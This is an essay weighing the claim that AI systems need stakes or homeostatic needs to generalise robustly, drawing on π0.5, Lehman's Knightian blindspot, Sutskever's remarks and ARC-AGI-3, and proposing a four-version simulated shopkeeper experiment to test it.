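Robots have trouble in houses they have never seen. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot-control model called π0.5 on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in new homes. It could often do the job, though with mistakes. Performance in unfamiliar homes improved as the company added more homes to the training data, and with about 100 homes the model did nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. The robots' stakes did not change, so this part of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar homes came from missing data.

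Joel Lehman and colleagues (2025) think more data will not be enough. In *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, they discuss uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability, which they name after the economist Frank Knight. Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward over situations that resemble those in training, which leaves out events nobody thought to include. Their example is a self-driving car that has trained only in the United States and must drive in Britain with no further practice, as human drivers manage to do on holiday.

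Lehman, who also co-wrote Christov-Moore and colleagues' paper, contrasts such machines with evolution. Species that do well in unfamiliar places come from lineages that survived many unforeseen changes, while countless others died out. Stakes play a role here, but they belong mainly to the lineage, since a beetle can inherit a robust body without caring about anything. Engineers could similarly keep a large and varied population of programs and discard those that failed surprise tests, without any program representing its own survival. Lehman and colleagues describe a blind spot that researchers could correct, rather than a permanent ceiling on machines without needs.

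In the best-known complaint about generalisation, Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples was a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a worse career than a talented classmate who practised for 100 hours. He suggested that companies may make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on.

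His explanation only partly supports the case for affect. He thinks that people have a very robust value function, which lets a teenager sense how badly she is driving and learn in about ten hours without a teacher. But evolution can't have prepared people specifically for mathematics or programming, and they still learn these faster than machines do. He infers that people may simply have "better machine learning, period". He also stresses *continual learning*, in which a system keeps acquiring skills while it is in use. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

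The results on ARC-AGI-3 have made part of Sutskever's November 2025 remark out of date. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize counts only actions in the game, and Astra had first learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It may learn a new game faster than people while needing much more experience overall. Neither fact is evidence about what Astra stands to lose.

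### Four defences

Someone who believes the necessity claim can accept all of these results and argue that the systems either have stakes indirectly or aren't really intelligent.

One defence of the claimed ceiling is that language models get their sense of what matters from human text. This is plausible, since Claude has acquired internal representations of emotions that influence its choices. Testing the defence would require training a general-purpose agent without human text, in many varied simulated worlds. If the defence is right, the agent should hit a ceiling unless it has stakes of its own. AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 without studying human games and became stronger than any person, but it was too narrow to settle the matter. Even if a general-purpose agent without stakes did hit a ceiling, the defence would have replaced the original claim, that the machine itself needs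 stakes, with the claim that intelligence needs values from a living source.

Another defence is that people supply the machine's upkeep. Engineers keep the power on, replace broken chips and restart failed runs, so the machine does not have to maintain itself as an animal does. If this means that a machine and its owners together form a system with stakes, no evidence could count against it, because every working machine has someone who maintains it. A narrower, testable version is that models seem robust only because people notice and correct their mistakes. If so, performance should drop sharply as human corrections become rarer, even if electricity and repairs continue. Vending-Bench is a small test of this kind, and the early models' breakdowns fit the narrower version better than the newer models' improvement does.

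A third reply is that the reward in training already counts as stakes, since training changed a network more when it earned little reward. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow that ordinary reinforcement learning agents have "a formal level of embodiment", because rewards from their surroundings change how they act. But counting reward as stakes would make the necessity claim almost empty. Every network that learned by reward would have stakes, so none of them could be a counterexample, and engineers would have no reason to build anything new. It would also contradict proponents such as Man and colleagues, who distinguish homeostasis from maximising an arbitrary reward and write that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game". They also criticise earlier projects for labelling arbitrary values "homeostatic" when nothing about the system depended on them.

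The claim could be made testable by requiring rewards to continue after training. Most models stop changing once people start using them, so a mistake doesn't affect their later behavior unless it is recorded in their notes. A model that kept learning from consequences might well be more robust. But this would show only the benefit of continued learning, which doesn't require consequences that harm the model.

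The last defence is that these tests don't measure real intelligence. That may be true of any particular test, and ARC Prize said so of its own before the scores rose. But the objection is empty if defenders raise it only after each success, or define intelligence as pairing thoughts with feelings. To keep the claim testable, they should name a task in advance, such as running a real shop for two years through a recession, and say what result would change their minds.

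### An experiment with four shopkeepers

A controlled experiment could run the same language model in four versions of a simulated shop, with the same memory and the same information about the business in each. The versions would differ in the model's goal and in what determines its thinking budget, the amount of text it may generate before each decision.

| Version | Goal | Thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
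| Profit only | Make money | Fixed |
| Broad goal | Make money and keep the shop open | Fixed |
| Stakes | Make money and keep the shop open | Rises and falls with its own income |
| Matched | Make money and keep the shop open | Copies the budget of a partner in the stakes version |

The stakes version would be vulnerable as well as mortal. Bad decisions would leave it less able to think, making further bad decisions more likely, and if it ran out of money the researchers would end it for good. The matched version's budget would rise and fall with its partner's, regardless of its own decisions. Psychologists use this design in animal experiments to separate the effect of an event from that of being able to control it. Here it would rule out the possibility that a varying budget helps by itself. The controls for the digit classifier left a similar possibility open.

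All four versions would first practise under their own conditions with the same total computing power, so that any stakes had a chance to affect their decisions. The fixed budgets would equal the average budget of the stakes version. A separate team would then choose changes that the builders knew nothing about. For example, customers who looked the same might start buying different goods, or a trusted supplier might begin sending nine bottles and charging for ten. The researchers would measure how much money each version lost before it adjusted and how often it recovered.

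The researchers would also run every version with and without continual learning, and at 1, 10 and 100 times the original computing power. Experienced shopkeepers would play the same simulation to set a human standard. If 60 per cent of one version's runs recovered and 70 per cent of another's did, they would need about 350 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. About 80 runs of each would be enough if the rates were 60 and 80 per cent.

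The claim that stakes give an advantage would gain support if the stakes version beat both the broad-goal and the matched versions, especially after the least familiar changes. If it beat only the profit-only version, the broader goal would explain the benefit. If continual learning helped all the versions equally and stakes added nothing, a lack of stakes would poorly explain the failures in this kind of work.

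The necessity claim would gain support only if the versions without stakes leveled off below the human standard as computing power increased, while the version with stakes kept improving. This result would not prove the claim, because another design without stakes might do as well. If the versions without stakes matched the shopkeepers, the claim would be wrong about running a shop, and a defender would have to name another kind of problem that requires stakes.

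She could object that the shopkeeper's stakes are not real, because its program would survive on a disk and only a living body can truly lose anything. But she would have to say so before the experiment began, and accept that success by the stakes version would then be no evidence for her view.
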